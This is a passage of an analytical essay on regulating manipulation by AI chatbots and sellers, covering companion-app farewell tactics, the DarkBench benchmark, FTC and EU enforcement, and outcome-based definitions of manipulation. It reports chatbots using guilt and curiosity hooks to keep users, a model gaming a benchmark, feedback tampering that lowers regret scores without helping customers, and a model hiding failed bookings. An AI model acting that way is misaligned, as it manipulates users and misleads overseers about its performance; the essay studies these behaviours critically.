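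In the study, GPT-4o played the user in short conversations on six popular companion apps. It said goodbye after four exchanges and recorded the reply, 200 times on each app. On five of the apps, 37.4% of the replies used at least one of six manipulative tactics, with rates from 13.5% on Chai to 59% on PolyBuzz. The sixth app, Flourish, which focuses on well-being, never used any of them, so a companion chatbot can work without these tactics.

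The researchers then tested five of the tactics on 1,161 adults, who chatted with a companion called Jessie for 15 minutes and said goodbye. Jessie replied with either a neutral farewell or one of the tactics. People could then leave or keep chatting for up to 10 minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read a similar exchange and rated how likely they would be to stop using such an app.

| Jessie's reply to the goodbye | Average time stayed | Messages sent | Intention to quit the app (0–100) |
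|---|---|---|---|
| A neutral farewell | 16 seconds | 0.2 | 46 |
| A hint that Jessie has one more thing to say | 98 seconds | 3.6 | 43 |
| Grabbing the user's arm, in words | 63 seconds | 1.6 | 74 |
| A demand for an answer | 55 seconds | 1.5 | 60 |
| Surprise that the user is leaving already | 43 seconds | 1.0 | 48 |
| A plea that Jessie exists only for the user | 42 seconds | 0.9 | 70 |

The hint kept people longest, and they stayed out of curiosity rather than enjoyment. In a follow-up with 1,160 people, it worked as well after five minutes of conversation as after fifteen. People rated it as more manipulative than a neutral farewell, but it did not make them significantly more likely to want to quit the app.

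A drafter who listed the most offensive tactics would probably start with the grabbed arm and the desperate plea. Those two drive away the most customers, so a careful company already has a reason to avoid them, as with the aggressive designs in Luguri and Strahilevitz's experiment, and the ban would not cover the most effective tactic.

A list that named the hint could achieve more. The hint kept people 82 seconds longer than a neutral farewell did, and the next best tactic kept them 47 seconds longer. A company that could not use the hint or a near-copy of it would keep about 58% of the effect on time and about 40% of the effect on messages. But near-copies are easy to write. The researchers mention one in which a chatbot says it took a selfie today and asks whether the user wants to see it.

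The experiment tested each tactic with a single sentence, so another plea might have worked better than the hint. The participants were also paid to talk to a stranger, and a lonely person who has talked to the same companion for a year might respond much more strongly to guilt.

#### Would the rules catch it?

De Freitas and colleagues argue that these tactics fit the AI Act's description of manipulative techniques. That is plausible, but the Act also requires significant harm, and losing 82 seconds is a small one. A million such goodbyes would add up to almost 23,000 hours, but even that might not count if no individual lost more than a minute or two. An authority would have a stronger case if it showed that an app kept a vulnerable teenager awake every night. The general ban in the proposed Digital Fairness Act has no such threshold and fits the hint better.

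American state laws on companion chatbots mostly address dangers other than manipulation. New York's law, which has applied since November 2025, requires operators to respond to signs of suicidal thoughts and to remind users that they are not talking to a human, both at the start and at least every three hours of continued use. California's, which has applied since January 2026, also requires safeguards against suicide and self-harm. Every three hours, operators must remind users they know to be minors to take a break. Neither law names the goodbye tactics, and a chatbot could draw back a user who tries to leave after 20 minutes, before the three-hour reminder is due.

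An earlier version of the California bill would have required operators to take reasonable steps to stop chatbots from giving rewards at unpredictable intervals or encouraging people to use them more. The part about encouraging more use could have covered the hint, but legislators removed the provision before passing the bill.

China's internet regulator went further than either state in the draft rules it published in December 2025. The rules named emotional manipulation and "emotional traps", and prohibited companies from making dependence a design goal. They also required companion services to offer an easy way out and to stop promptly when a user asked to leave with a button or keyword. A company could not get around this last rule with a new tactic, because any reply that continued the conversation would break it. The rule resembles the earlier idea of requiring a booking chatbot to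 report every failed booking.

Its weak point is deciding when a user has asked to leave. "Stop" is clear, but "I'm going to head off now" may not match any keyword. A company could recognize only a few formal commands and let its chatbot answer every ordinary goodbye as before. The regulator could prevent this by requiring services to treat ordinary farewells as requests to leave. Software can detect these fairly easily. De Freitas and colleagues used a list of 60 common phrases and found it highly accurate when they checked a sample by hand.

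OpenAI's Model Spec would probably prohibit the plea, because it forbids models to escalate emotional closeness. The hint expresses no closeness, so OpenAI would have to rely on its broader rule against steering users. OpenAI has also trained a model to use a similar hook less often. Its *Model Release Notes* (2026) describe a March update that reduced "teaser-style phrasing", such as "You'll never believe…". The notes present this as an improvement in style, and the examples come from ordinary answers, not goodbyes.

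For teenagers, OpenAI relies more on restricting subjects. In *Updating Model Spec with teen protections*, OpenAI tells models to take extra care with romantic roleplay, among other risks. Ortutay (2026), in *Meet OpenAI’s ChatGPT for Teens, which doesn’t talk about sex or suicide*, describes a version of ChatGPT that avoids both subjects and offers help with homework. A subject is easier to check for than manipulation, but a list of forbidden subjects would not stop a chatbot from using the hint in a conversation about algebra.

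### How a benchmark becomes a list

A benchmark is a standard test that lets developers compare models. It does not forbid anything, but it can turn into an enumerated ban once developers train their models to score well on it. Kran, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *DarkBench*, built one for dark patterns in chatbots, with 660 prompts in six categories:

- **brand bias:** favouring the developer's own products
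- **user retention:** fostering a false sense of friendship
- **sycophancy:** reinforcing the user's beliefs with even slight dishonesty
- **anthropomorphization:** claiming or implying that the chatbot is a person
- **harmful generation:** producing dangerous or misleading content
- **sneaking:** changing the meaning of a text while summarizing or rephrasing it

The researchers wrote a definition and some sample prompts for each category, and used language models to generate more prompts. They gave the prompts to 14 models. Three of these, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o, also judged all the replies against the definitions. The Gemini judge was more lenient towards Gemini models on brand bias than the other two judges were. On average, 48% of the replies contained the dark pattern being tested. The rate was highest for sneaking, at 79%, and lowest for sycophancy, at 13%. The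 prompts were designed to provoke bad behaviour, so these rates would be much too high as estimates for everyday conversations.

Models from the same company tended to get similar scores, and Anthropic's had the lowest. Kran and colleagues suggest that this reflects the companies' policies and attitudes to safety. If so, a company's training choices affect how much its models manipulate, but the comparison can't separate the effect of written policies from other differences between companies.

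The choice of categories greatly affects the scores. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the best overall result, at 30%, even though it changed the meaning of texts in 84% of the sneaking tests. Without that category, its average would have been about 20%. The researchers tried nine patterns before settling on six, and they do not claim to cover everything. They mention that other kinds of product might show nagging and confirm shaming.

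They also suggest training models against the benchmark to remove dark patterns. A developer who did this would penalize only the six named behaviours, as the judges understood them. The score could fall to zero while the model nagged its users as much as before. A company that advertised the score would also have little reason to look for patterns that the test doesn't measure.

DarkBench has a category called user retention, but defines it in terms of false friendship. A chatbot that responds to a goodbye by hinting that it has one more thing to mention hasn't claimed to be the user's friend, or even to be human. It could therefore pass the user retention test while using the tactic that retained users best in the experiments by De Freitas and colleagues.

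Training on the six categories might still reduce other kinds of manipulation, just as penalizing cheating at number puzzles reduced a different kind of cheating on programming problems. Developers could check this by leaving out each category in turn, training a model on the other five and testing it on the one left out. If the model manipulated less in the omitted category every time, the training would be having an effect beyond the categories it covered.

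## Do broad legal standards catch what lists miss?

Laws usually deal with the gaps in a list by using a general clause, and the United States has relied on one for more than a century. When Congress was creating the FTC in 1914, a Senate committee considered listing the unfair business practices that the agency should stop, but chose a general prohibition. A manufacturers' representative had argued that there were too many to define, and that if Congress wrote 20 of them into the law, people could easily invent others. The negotiators who settled the final text gave the same reason, adding that there is "no limit to human inventiveness in this field". The U.S. Supreme Court quoted the committee's and the negotiators' reports in *Federal Trade Commission v. Sperry & Hutchinson Co* (1972).

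In the same year, Congress also passed the Clayton Act, which banned a list of particular practices, such as price discrimination. According to Freer (1938), in *The Federal Trade Commission and the Consumer*, these practices had been prominent in the growth of monopolies over the previous two decades. American law therefore combined a list with a general clause from the start.

### How much did Congress mean to forbid?

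The 1914 clause banned "unfair methods of competition" without defining them. *Unfair Methods of Competition under Section 5* (Werden, 2023) argues that Congress meant this to be a narrow power. George Rublee, who drafted the clause, told President Wilson that competition is unfair when it shuts out rivals who are efficient enough to survive. Senator Albert Cummins, a leading supporter, assured colleagues that the clause would apply only to competition that aimed to destroy competition. On this reading, the ban covered any method that did this kind of harm, but not a lie that only cheated shoppers.

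Denison, a federal appeals judge, had reached a similar conclusion in 1923 in *L. B. Silver Co. v. Federal Trade Commission of America*, a case about the pedigree of pigs. He reviewed nearly a thousand pages of reports and debates and decided that Congress had been concerned with monopoly. He warned that if the FTC could act against any misleading advertisement, it would end up policing fire sales where there had been no fire. The British blacklist now bans a very similar practice, the false closing-down sale.

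Other evidence supports a broader reading. Averitt (1980), in *The Meaning of "Unfair Methods of Competition" in Section 5*, quotes the bill's sponsor, Senator Francis Newlands, who wanted a phrase with "an elastic character" that would meet every new practice. Congress also added the words "methods of" because "unfair competition" already had a limited legal meaning, passing off one firm's goods as another's. But Newlands was speaking of new practices that would gradually bring about monopoly, which fits Werden's account. The sponsors clearly wanted to cover methods nobody had thought of yet, but it is much less clear that they wanted to cover every kind of harm.

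### From a slimming remedy to a three-part test

The FTC soon lost a case because of the limit on harm. A company called Raladam sold an "obesity cure" that contained thyroid extract, and advertised it as scientific and safe. The FTC ordered the company to stop, and the case reached the U.S. Supreme Court as *Federal Trade Commission v. Raladam Co.* (1931). The Court accepted that many people could not take the product safely without medical advice, but ruled against the FTC because nobody had shown that the advertisements hurt Raladam's competitors. Justice George Sutherland, who had voted against the bill as a senator in 1914, wrote the opinion.

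Three years later the Court read the same words more broadly. A confectioner was selling packs of penny sweets in which a child might find extra sweets or a prize. Any competitor could have copied the idea, but the Court let the FTC stop it because it exploited children. In 1938 Congress removed the remaining doubt by adding a ban on "unfair or deceptive acts or practices", which protects consumers whether or not a competitor suffers. It had taken seven years to close the gap the Court had opened in a broad standard, about as long as it can take to add an item to a list.

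The new wording did not define unfairness. By the 1960s the FTC was asking whether a practice offended public policy, whether it was immoral or unscrupulous, and whether it injured consumers. In 1978 it used this freedom to propose a ban on all television advertising to audiences with a significant share of children too young to understand that advertisements are meant to sell. The proposal would also have banned advertisements to older children for the foods that were worst for their teeth.

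*Advertising to Kids and the FTC* (Beales, 2004) describes the response to the agency's proposed rule on children's advertising. The public sent in more than 60,000 pages of comments. Congress let the agency's funding lapse, which closed it briefly in 1980, and passed a law barring it from basing such a rule on unfairness. FTC staff still believed that children aged six and under could not evaluate advertising, but they could find no workable way to restrict it, partly because the same programmes and advertisements appealed to older children as well. The general clause had allowed the agency to identify a harm, but preventing that harm required a specific rule that the agency could not write.

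Beales, who ran consumer protection at the FTC when the article appeared, blames the backlash mainly on the agency going too far, but accepts that the affected industries lobbied hard. Herrine (2021), in *The Folklore of Unfairness*, calls this the standard explanation for why the FTC now uses its unfairness power so rarely, and the title suggests some scepticism. Whatever the cause, the agency became cautious. In an earlier speech that the FTC published, Beales said that it almost entirely avoided the unfairness standard in the 1990s and sometimes stretched deception to cover practices that were really unfair.

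In December 1980 the FTC had adopted a stricter test, which Congress wrote into law in 1994. A practice is unfair only if the injury to consumers meets three conditions:

- it is substantial
- benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh it
- consumers could not reasonably have avoided it

The FTC can treat a small loss to each of many people as substantial, but the EU's AI Act leaves unclear whether such losses count. In the 1980s, for example, the pest-control company Orkin raised the annual fee on 207,000 contracts that had promised a fixed price. The increase was about $7 a year per customer, but it brought in more than $7.5 million. The FTC found no deception in how Orkin had made the contracts, but it ruled that breaking them was unfair.

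Deception has its own test, which doesn't require the FTC to weigh benefits. The agency must show that a claim, omission or practice is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer about something that would affect their choice. This could cover the mattress seller who mentions three favourable facts and leaves out seven unfavourable ones, a technique that is almost impossible to put on a list. It could also cover the renewed sales with accurate countdown clocks, if the clocks led shoppers to think the price was about to rise.

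The FTC would have a harder time acting against the companion chatbot that responds to a goodbye by hinting that it has one more thing to say. The hint may not mislead anyone, so the FTC might have to argue that it is unfair rather than deceptive. But the user could close the app, and the loss of a minute or two is hard to value even when many people suffer it. The FTC also says emotional effects will not ordinarily make a practice unfair. A standard that lists no methods can therefore still miss a manipulative technique because of the kind of harm it causes.

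### Two American results from 2025

In its largest case about dark patterns, the FTC sued Amazon in June 2023, accusing it of enrolling people in Prime without their consent and deliberately making cancellation difficult. The two sides settled in September 2025, on the fourth day of the trial. According to the FTC, Amazon agreed to pay a $1 billion civil penalty and $1.5 billion in refunds to an estimated 35 million customers. The company neither admitted nor denied the allegations (Willkie, 2025).

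The general clause only partly explains this outcome, because the FTC also relied on the Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act, a 2010 law. According to JURIST's *FTC settles Amazon Prime deceptive practices suit for $2.5B* (2025), the act requires sellers of automatically renewing subscriptions to disclose all the important terms first, get the customer's informed consent, and provide a simple way to stop the charges. The general clause alone doesn't normally let the FTC obtain a civil penalty for a first offence, so the billion-dollar penalty depended on the more specific law.

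The settlement then made the requirements even more specific. Amazon must provide a clear button for declining Prime, and the button can no longer read "No, I don't want Free Shipping". Customers must be able to cancel by the same method they used to sign up. Like the 28-day limit on Emma's timers, these terms turn the result of one argument into requirements that an inspector can check.

The FTC had also tried to write detailed requirements for every seller. Its "click-to-cancel" rule would have made businesses offer an easy way to end a subscription. A federal appeals court struck it down on 8 July 2025, days before the main requirements were due to apply. The court ruled on procedural grounds, according to National Law Review's *Eighth Circuit Vacates FTC's "Click-to-Cancel" Negative Option Rule* (2025). The FTC had wrongly estimated that the rule would affect the economy by less than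 $100 million, and had therefore skipped a preliminary analysis of the alternatives.

The decision to vacate the FTC's click-to-cancel rule shows that an agency can spend years on a detailed rule and lose it over a missing document. It is not evidence that such rules work badly once in force, because the judges said they did not endorse unfair subscription practices, according to Bloomberg Government's *FTC's Click-to-Cancel Rule Vacated by Federal Appeals Court* (2025). Broader laws were already available, and the FTC used them to settle with Amazon eleven weeks after the decision.

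### General clauses in Europe

The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, the source of the European blacklist, also has a general clause. It covers practices that lack professional diligence and are likely to affect the average consumer's decisions, which is essentially the British test. More than 70 judgments by the EU's Court of Justice have helped clarify the directive, so businesses have much more guidance than its text alone.

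An Italian case shows how these broad standards can cover a new practice. In 2018 Italy's competition authority fined Apple €10 million and Samsung €5 million for pressing customers to install software updates that made older phones work worse. No item on the blacklist described this practice. The authority relied on the Italian versions of the directive's broader standards and finished within a year of opening its investigation.

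Article 25 of the Digital Services Act is even broader. It bans online platforms from designing interfaces that deceive or manipulate users, or that otherwise impair their ability to make free and informed decisions. On 5 December 2025 the European Commission fined X, formerly Twitter, €120 million in its first decision that a company had broken the Act. One breach concerned the blue tick, which had once shown that X had verified who was behind an account. Now anyone could buy it without an identity check. The Commission concluded that the tick deceived users about which accounts were authentic and exposed them to impersonation.

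The European blacklist bans displaying a trust mark without the necessary authorisation, but X was issuing its own mark, the tick, so that item would not obviously apply. The general ban in Article 25 covered this near-copy of a listed practice without anyone having to amend the list. However, the fine also punished X for breaching duties on advertising transparency and researchers' access to data, so only part of it was for the tick. It is also arguable whether Article 25 applies, because it excludes practices that consumer law covers and X was selling the tick to consumers.

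The table compares these cases with two from earlier in the story, the Emma investigation and the French fines over cookie banners.

| Case | Main legal basis | Time taken | What the authority had to show about the design | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emma (UK) | Broad standards | 3½ years from the start of the investigation | The timers misled people in a way likely to change the average consumer's decision | Admission and promises |
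| Apple and Samsung (Italy) | Broad standards | Under a year | The updates and the way the companies promoted them were unfair | €15 million |
| X (EU) | Broad ban, plus transparency duties | About 2 years | The tick deceived users | €120 million for all breaches |
| Amazon (US) | Broad clause, plus a subscription law | 2¼ years from the lawsuit | Disclosure came too late, consent was missing or cancelling was not simple | $2.5 billion |
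| Google and Facebook (France) | Requirement that refusing be as easy as accepting | 9 months from the deadline | Refusing took more clicks than accepting | €210 million |

The French case required the simplest proof and was among the quickest, but five cases from different countries can't show that specific requirements are always faster to enforce. The Italian authority was about as quick using a broad standard. The size of a fine also depends on the company's size and the legal maximum. Amazon's $2.5 billion was only about 0.4% of its 2024 revenue.

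### The case for lists

The Amazon lawsuit allows one close comparison, because the same judge considered a precise requirement and a vaguer one. MediaPost's *Amazon Violated Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act, Judge Rules* reports that the FTC won before trial on its claim that Amazon collected billing details before disclosing Prime's terms. Images from Amazon's own website showed this, and the judge found that no reasonable jury could decide otherwise. But the judge left a jury to decide whether cancelling was "simple" and whether people had been tricked into joining. The FTC pointed out that one checkout page called Prime "free" four times, while Amazon's expert testified that the design made people more likely to notice the important terms.

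Violations of a precise ban are therefore easier to prove, which also helps an agency with few lawyers. If a case under a broad standard takes ten times as much work, the agency can bring only a tenth as many, and most offenders can expect to get away with it. Even a list with large gaps may then prevent more manipulation than a standard with none, at least until sellers find the gaps.

Lists also give fair warning. People should be able to find out what the law forbids before they act, particularly if it can punish them. Amazon argued that it had not had fair notice of how the FTC interpreted the subscription law, but the court rejected this, according to Courthouse News. A later claim that the law was too vague also failed, according to Goodwin's *FTC Settles with Amazon over Enrollment and Cancellation Processes for Prime Memberships* (2025). Amazon can afford excellent legal advice, but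 a family firm without it might cancel a lawful second spring sale for fear of breaking the law, and shoppers would lose a genuine discount.

The most serious argument against broad standards is that they give officials too much power. In the 1914 debates that Werden describes, Senator William Borah objected that commissioners would judge businesses by whatever economic standard they favoured at the time. Senator James Reed thought the clause granted more power "than was ever possessed by king or potentate". These fears had some basis. According to Beales's speech, Michael Pertschuk, who chaired the FTC in the late 1970s, suggested using unfairness against tax cheats, polluters and employers of illegal immigrants. An official who can call anything manipulative could target a political opponent's campaign or an unpopular charity, and a list of named techniques makes that harder.

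Courts can limit this danger, and the three-part test was meant to do the same. But each extra condition gives the authority more to prove, so many of the safeguards on a general clause also make it slower to apply and narrower in scope.

### When is a rule cheaper than a standard?

Louis Kaplow, a professor of law and economics at Harvard, gave the best-known answer in *Rules versus Standards* (1992). He distinguishes rules from standards by when the law's content is decided. A speed limit of 55 miles per hour is a rule, because lawmakers decide in advance what counts as too fast. A ban on "excessive" speed is a standard, because a court decides after the driver has acted. Both require someone to work out what speed is too fast, but a rule requires that effort once, at the start, while a standard requires some of it again whenever a driver plans a journey or a court hears a case.

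Rules are therefore better suited to conduct that happens often and in much the same way. Suppose that drafting a rule costs F more than drafting a standard, and that each case costs s under the standard and r under the rule. With N cases, the rule is cheaper overall if

N × (s − r) > F

For example, a ban on false countdown timers might cost £2 million more to draft than a ban on unfair practices. If each case costs £500,000 under the general ban and £100,000 under the specific one, the savings cover the extra drafting cost after five cases. If 10,000 shops each spend £300 less on legal advice because they know what the specific ban covers, they save £3 million, which exceeds the extra drafting cost even if no case reaches court.

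Substitution changes this calculation by reducing N, although Kaplow was not writing about persuaders that search for loopholes. If shops abandon the false timer within weeks and move to renewed sales, there will be few cases about false timers. The regulator must spend another £2 million to ban renewed sales, and the same again for whatever comes next. The ban on timers may still have been worthwhile if the replacements are weaker. But against a program that generates a different appeal for each customer, most bans would cover a technique that would not have been used again anyway.

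A broad standard doesn't have to be redrafted for each new technique, but regulators still have to argue that each one breaches it. If each case costs £500,000, an agency with £5 million a year can bring ten a year. It could not examine a million conversations one by one, so it would have to bring a single case about the system that produced them and prove what that system tended to do. The FTC did something similar when it challenged Amazon's enrolment process instead of suing over each customer.

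Precedent also makes the two kinds of law more alike. After a court has ruled that a particular timer is misleading, other sellers can treat the decision almost as a rule, and the next case is cheaper. On Kaplow's account, a general clause therefore deals with rare or novel practices and shows lawmakers which practices have become common enough to list.

### What tax law suggests about combining the two

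Tax law is a good place to study how a broad standard works alongside specific rules, because it consists largely of specific rules and taxpayers pay skilled advisers to search for gaps in them. Many countries have added a general anti-avoidance rule, which lets the tax authority cancel the benefit of an arrangement that follows the wording of the specific rules but defeats their purpose.

Canada has had such a rule since 1988, and its Supreme Court applied it to a clear example of a nearest unblocked strategy in *Deans Knight Income Corp. v. Canada* (2023). Canadian law stops a company from using old losses to reduce the tax on a new business after control of the company changes hands. Deans Knight had about C$90 million of unused losses. An investor bought too few voting shares to take control in the legal sense, but obtained much the same power through a contract. The company then started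 a new business and deducted the old losses from its profits. The Court ruled for the government because the arrangement achieved what the restriction existed to prevent.

The rule does not close every gap. In *Canada v. Alta Energy Luxembourg S.A.R.L.* (2021), a company moved its Canadian shares to Luxembourg and used a tax treaty to avoid Canadian tax on a gain of more than C$380 million. The majority allowed the arrangement because Canada had knowingly agreed to the exemption. The British advertising authority likewise respected a deliberate gap when it considered the pictures of unnamed pizzas.

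Between 2005 and 2023, the Supreme Court decided six appeals about the rule, and the government won four. This is reasonable evidence that a general rule can defeat schemes that comply with specific ones. It can't show how much avoidance the rule prevented, because schemes that advisers decided not to sell never reach court.

Proof was again slow and demanding. The Deans Knight arrangement dated from 2008, and the final ruling came about 15 years later. In *Canada Trustco Mortgage Co. v. Canada* (2005), the Court had placed the burden of showing abuse on the government and given taxpayers the benefit of the doubt. For most of its history, the Canadian rule also carried no penalty of its own. A taxpayer who lost had to pay the tax with interest, so an aggressive scheme could be worth the risk. Parliament added a penalty in 2024 and made the rule easier to apply.

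Britain adopted a more cautious version in 2013. Its rule covers a tax arrangement only if nobody could reasonably regard it as reasonable, and the tax authority must consult an independent panel before applying the rule. The panel published its first opinion in 2017, against a scheme that rewarded a company's directors in gold bullion. These safeguards address much of the concern that officials will act arbitrarily, but they also exclude clever schemes that someone could reasonably defend.

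Consumer law could borrow this approach, and the proposed Digital Fairness Act's ban on circumvention partly does. A shop that ran one short sale after another to escape a ban on false timers would be much like Deans Knight, because both schemes produce the result that a specific rule was meant to prevent. But tax officials can calculate how much tax a scheme saved, while a consumer regulator would find it much harder to calculate what a shopper lost by hurrying.

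Like the proposed ban on circumvention, an anti-avoidance rule would miss substitute techniques that respect the purpose of the original ban, such as a sales chatbot's use of flattery instead of invented deadlines.

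## Can manipulation by an AI system be defined by its outcome?

A rule that defined manipulation by its effect on people would treat a chatbot's flattery and its invented deadlines alike if both pushed customers into the same bad decision, so nobody would have to keep a list of banned techniques up to date. But someone would have to decide which effects count and how to measure them, and a model trained on that measure might learn to satisfy it without treating people any better.

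### Method, motive or result

Philosophers disagree about whether manipulation should be defined by its effects. *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines online manipulation as using information technology to influence people's decisions covertly, by exploiting weaknesses in how they decide. This definition is mainly about method, but it also depends partly on the result, because the influence has to stay hidden. If a car buyer sees through a salesman's appeal to pride, the salesman has tried to manipulate the buyer and failed.

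The philosopher Michael Klenk, in *(Online) Manipulation*, objects that whether someone manipulates should depend on what that person does, not on whether the target notices. Klenk also describes manipulation that hides nothing. In one example, a father tells his daughter that her parents will be sick with fear if she visits New York, and she feels so guilty that she cancels the trip. Defenders of the hidden-influence view can reply that she knowingly acted on a bad reason, so nobody manipulated her. But if manipulation disappears once people notice it, their view awkwardly allows a government to educate the public and leave the manipulators alone.

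*Interpersonal Manipulation* calls Robert Noggle's 1996 account of manipulation the most influential one, but argues against it. The account starts from what goes wrong in the target's mind. Noggle holds that beliefs should be true, attention should go to what matters, and emotions should fit the situation. On his account, manipulation is the attempt to make someone fall short of these ideals as the manipulator sees them, so a salesman who believes his own false claim isn't manipulating anyone. Werner (2024), in *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation*, therefore classes the account as centred on the influencer. Other philosophers use an objective standard, under which the salesman might be manipulating his customers.

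Nagging fits neither account easily. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Noggle's 2025 version tries to cover it by including weak-willed choices. For example, a parent might buy a phone to stop a teenager's nagging despite knowing better.

Accounts that depend on motive are hard to apply to a program that runs A/B tests, since it has no opinion about what customers ought to believe. Klenk's own account fits such a program better. It has two conditions:

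- the influencer aims to get someone to do, think or feel something by some method
- the influencer disregards whether that method reveals any reasons the person has for doing so

A test that counts only sales almost automatically meets the second condition. Klenk first called this condition "carelessness" but changed it to "indifference" in *Rethinking Manipulation* because readers pictured lazy manipulators instead of cunning ones. Klenk's criterion is whether the method tends to reveal reasons, so a trick that fails still counts. The account is also broad enough to cover parents who get a small child to do something without appealing to reasons, and Klenk accepts that much of this is permissible. A legislator who adopted it would still need another way to decide which manipulation to ban.

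*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) identifies four features that a definition of manipulation by AI could use, and examines how to measure each. It does not choose among such accounts of manipulation.

| Feature | Meaning | Possible measurement | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incentive | Training rewards the system for changing people | Draw a causal diagram and look for a path from the system's actions, through the person, to its reward | A system may have an incentive and never act on it |
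| Intent | The system's planning takes account of how the influence serves its goal | See whether it adapts its behaviour to keep its influence | Researchers don't agree on what counts as planning |
| Covertness | The person doesn't know how the system is trying to change them | Ask people, or test how well they understand the system | The question itself can prompt people to say yes |
| Harm | The person ends up worse off | Compare with what would otherwise have happened | The answer depends on the comparison and on values |

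Of harm, covertness and intent, only harm is purely an outcome. Carroll and colleagues think covertness is probably necessary for manipulation too, since someone who knows about an influence and agrees to it has been persuaded rather than manipulated. They also warn against dropping intent. A system that tries random actions during training might happen to do something covert and harmful, and calling that manipulation seems too loose.

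In practice, researchers often return to named techniques. *CogManip* (2026), a test of how language models behave in long conversations, has rules for recognizing 15 manipulation strategies. The rule for one of them, doubling down, covers both method and motive. It applies only if the model plans in its private reasoning not to give way and then, in its reply, refuses to admit that its position is weak.

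### Two outcome tests

An outcome-based rule could use one of two tests. Under a changed-choice test, an influence is manipulative if the person would have chosen differently without it. Under an informed-endorsement test, it is manipulative if the person would not endorse the change after learning all the relevant facts, including how the influence worked. The second test resembles how the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) contrasts manipulation with rational persuasion, which it describes as honest and rational argument that leads people to "authentically endorse" their new beliefs.

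Priya, an invented customer, has £20,000 in a savings account. Her bank's chatbot recommends a risky fund that pays the bank a commission, and she buys it.

| What the chatbot does | Did it change her choice? | Would she reject the change if fully informed? |
|---|---|---|
| Explains the risks and likely returns fairly | Yes | No |
| Gives three favourable facts and leaves out seven unfavourable ones | Yes | Yes |
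| Falsely says the fund closes tonight, when she had already decided to buy | No | There is no change to reject |
| Falsely says the fund closes tonight, when it suits her but she would have put off buying | Yes | She would keep the fund but object to the lie |

The changed-choice test counts the fair explanation as manipulation, because advice is meant to change choices. Carroll and colleagues similarly point out that a program that orders mathematics exercises to help students learn would be useless if it could not try to change what students believe. The test also doesn't count the chatbot's lie as manipulation when the lie made no difference, although the chatbot showed Priya no more respect than if the lie had worked.

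Informed endorsement handles the fair explanation correctly and catches the misleading selection of true facts, which a list could hardly describe. It leaves the last row unsettled. If Priya only has to endorse the decision, the bank may lie to her for her own good. Most people think manipulation can wrong someone even when it benefits them, so a rule-maker would probably want her to endorse how the bank persuaded her too. She would then object to the false deadline because it was false, which is a judgment about method. The rule still has an advantage over a list, because Priya can object to a trick that no drafter thought of.

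### Compared with what?

Both tests compare what happened with what would have happened without the influence, but that baseline can be defined in several ways. Suppose that, of every 100 customers, 10 buy the fund with no advice, 18 after reading a factsheet, 25 after talking to a neutral chatbot and 30 after talking to the bank's chatbot. The bank's chatbot then accounts for 20, 12 or 5 of the sales, depending on the baseline. The bank would prefer to use the neutral chatbot as the baseline, while a critic would prefer no advice.

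The same difficulty affects real experiments. Akbulut and colleagues compared people who talked to their AI model with people who read cards, and reported each effect as an odds ratio, where 1 means no difference. On health topics, when the model had no instructions to use manipulative cues, the odds ratio for strengthening people's views was below 1. The model therefore looked less influential than the cards, but the same conversations might have looked influential compared with a group that read nothing.

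The simplest baseline for judging an outcome is the person's state before using the system. Carroll and colleagues reject it because people change anyway, often for the better, and a news service that kept its readers informed would count as harming them. A more careful baseline is how the person would have changed without the system. For a social media feed, "without the system" could mean random posts, posts in date order, a competitor's feed or no social media at all. The person might also have changed for the worse without the system. A feed that kept a user from drifting into extreme politics would then score badly for interfering.

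Even an agreed baseline may not reveal whose choice changed. If 18% of customers buy after a factsheet and 30% after the chatbot, sales rise by 12 points. Perhaps the chatbot persuaded 12% and put nobody off. At the other extreme, it put off all 18% who would have bought and persuaded a different 30%. If a is the share who would buy either way, the share whose choice changed is

(30% − a) + (18% − a) = 48% − 2a

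Since a can be anything from 0 to 18%, the answer lies between 12% and 48%. An authority could use the experiment to show that the chatbot sells more funds than a factsheet does. That may be enough to order the bank to change the chatbot, but the experiment can't prove that the chatbot changed Priya's mind, which matters if she wants compensation.

### Harm that arrives late

A bad investment can take years to lose money, and a good one can lose money through bad luck. Suppose a bank's chatbot advises some customers fairly and misleads others, and both groups buy a fund with a 40% chance of making a loss over five years. An authority that waited and counted the losers would find that 40% of the fairly advised customers looked harmed and 60% of the misled ones looked fine. It could compare the two groups' later satisfaction or wealth, but the bank might have replaced its chatbot many times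 by then.

The authority could avoid the wait by judging the advice on what the bank knew at the time. It would then examine whether the chatbot explained the risks properly and give little weight to the outcome.

A definition based on outcomes is also hard to apply to slow influence. Carroll and colleagues point out that a recommender system (a program that chooses what to show people) can't make anyone addicted in a single step, but might do so over many. Suppose a chatbot raises Priya's appetite for risk by one point on a 100-point scale each month. A test of any one conversation would find almost nothing, yet after four years she would have moved 48 points. A test that covered all four years could detect the change, but it would also pick up the effects of everything else that happened to her in that time.

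### When the influence changes the judge

By the end of those four years, Priya may think caution with money is cowardly. She may know every fact about the fund, the bank's commission and the chatbot's methods, and still endorse what happened, even though it would have appalled her at the start.

If the rule relies on the persuaded person's present judgment, a manipulator can pass by changing her values along with her choices. If it relies on her earlier judgment, it will also condemn some changes that most people consider good. A student may leave university with values that would have dismayed them at 18, even though no one manipulated them.

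Carroll and colleagues suggest asking people in advance how they want to change. A social network could ask users how much time they would like to spend on it next month, and take the answer into account. It could also ask afterwards whether they approve of a change. A rule that required both answers to be favourable would protect the earlier Priya and still let a student ask for a program that makes mathematics more appealing. But it would exclude good changes that nobody thought to ask for. Carroll and colleagues add that platforms have a conflict of interest when users want to spend less time on them, and that it may be wrong to honour some of people's wishes.

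### How a system can game the measure

To use an outcome in training or enforcement, someone has to turn it into a number, such as a satisfaction score, a rate of regret or the share of customers who approve. Manipulation can improve all of these numbers. Suppose a bank misleads 100 customers into buying a fund, and 40 of them would later regret it. The bank rewards its chatbot for low regret, and the chatbot learns to message customers after each fall in price, saying that experienced investors stay calm and only amateurs have doubts. Now only 20 customers regret buying the fund, although nobody's finances have improved. A chatbot that gave honest advice to half of those 40 customers could have produced the same score.

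Carroll and colleagues call this feedback tampering, in which a system influences people to give it better feedback without making them better off. They suggest that chatbots may already sound authoritative when they are wrong because the people who rated their answers in training found that tone convincing. The model that hid failed bookings had similarly learned to earn good ratings by misleading people.

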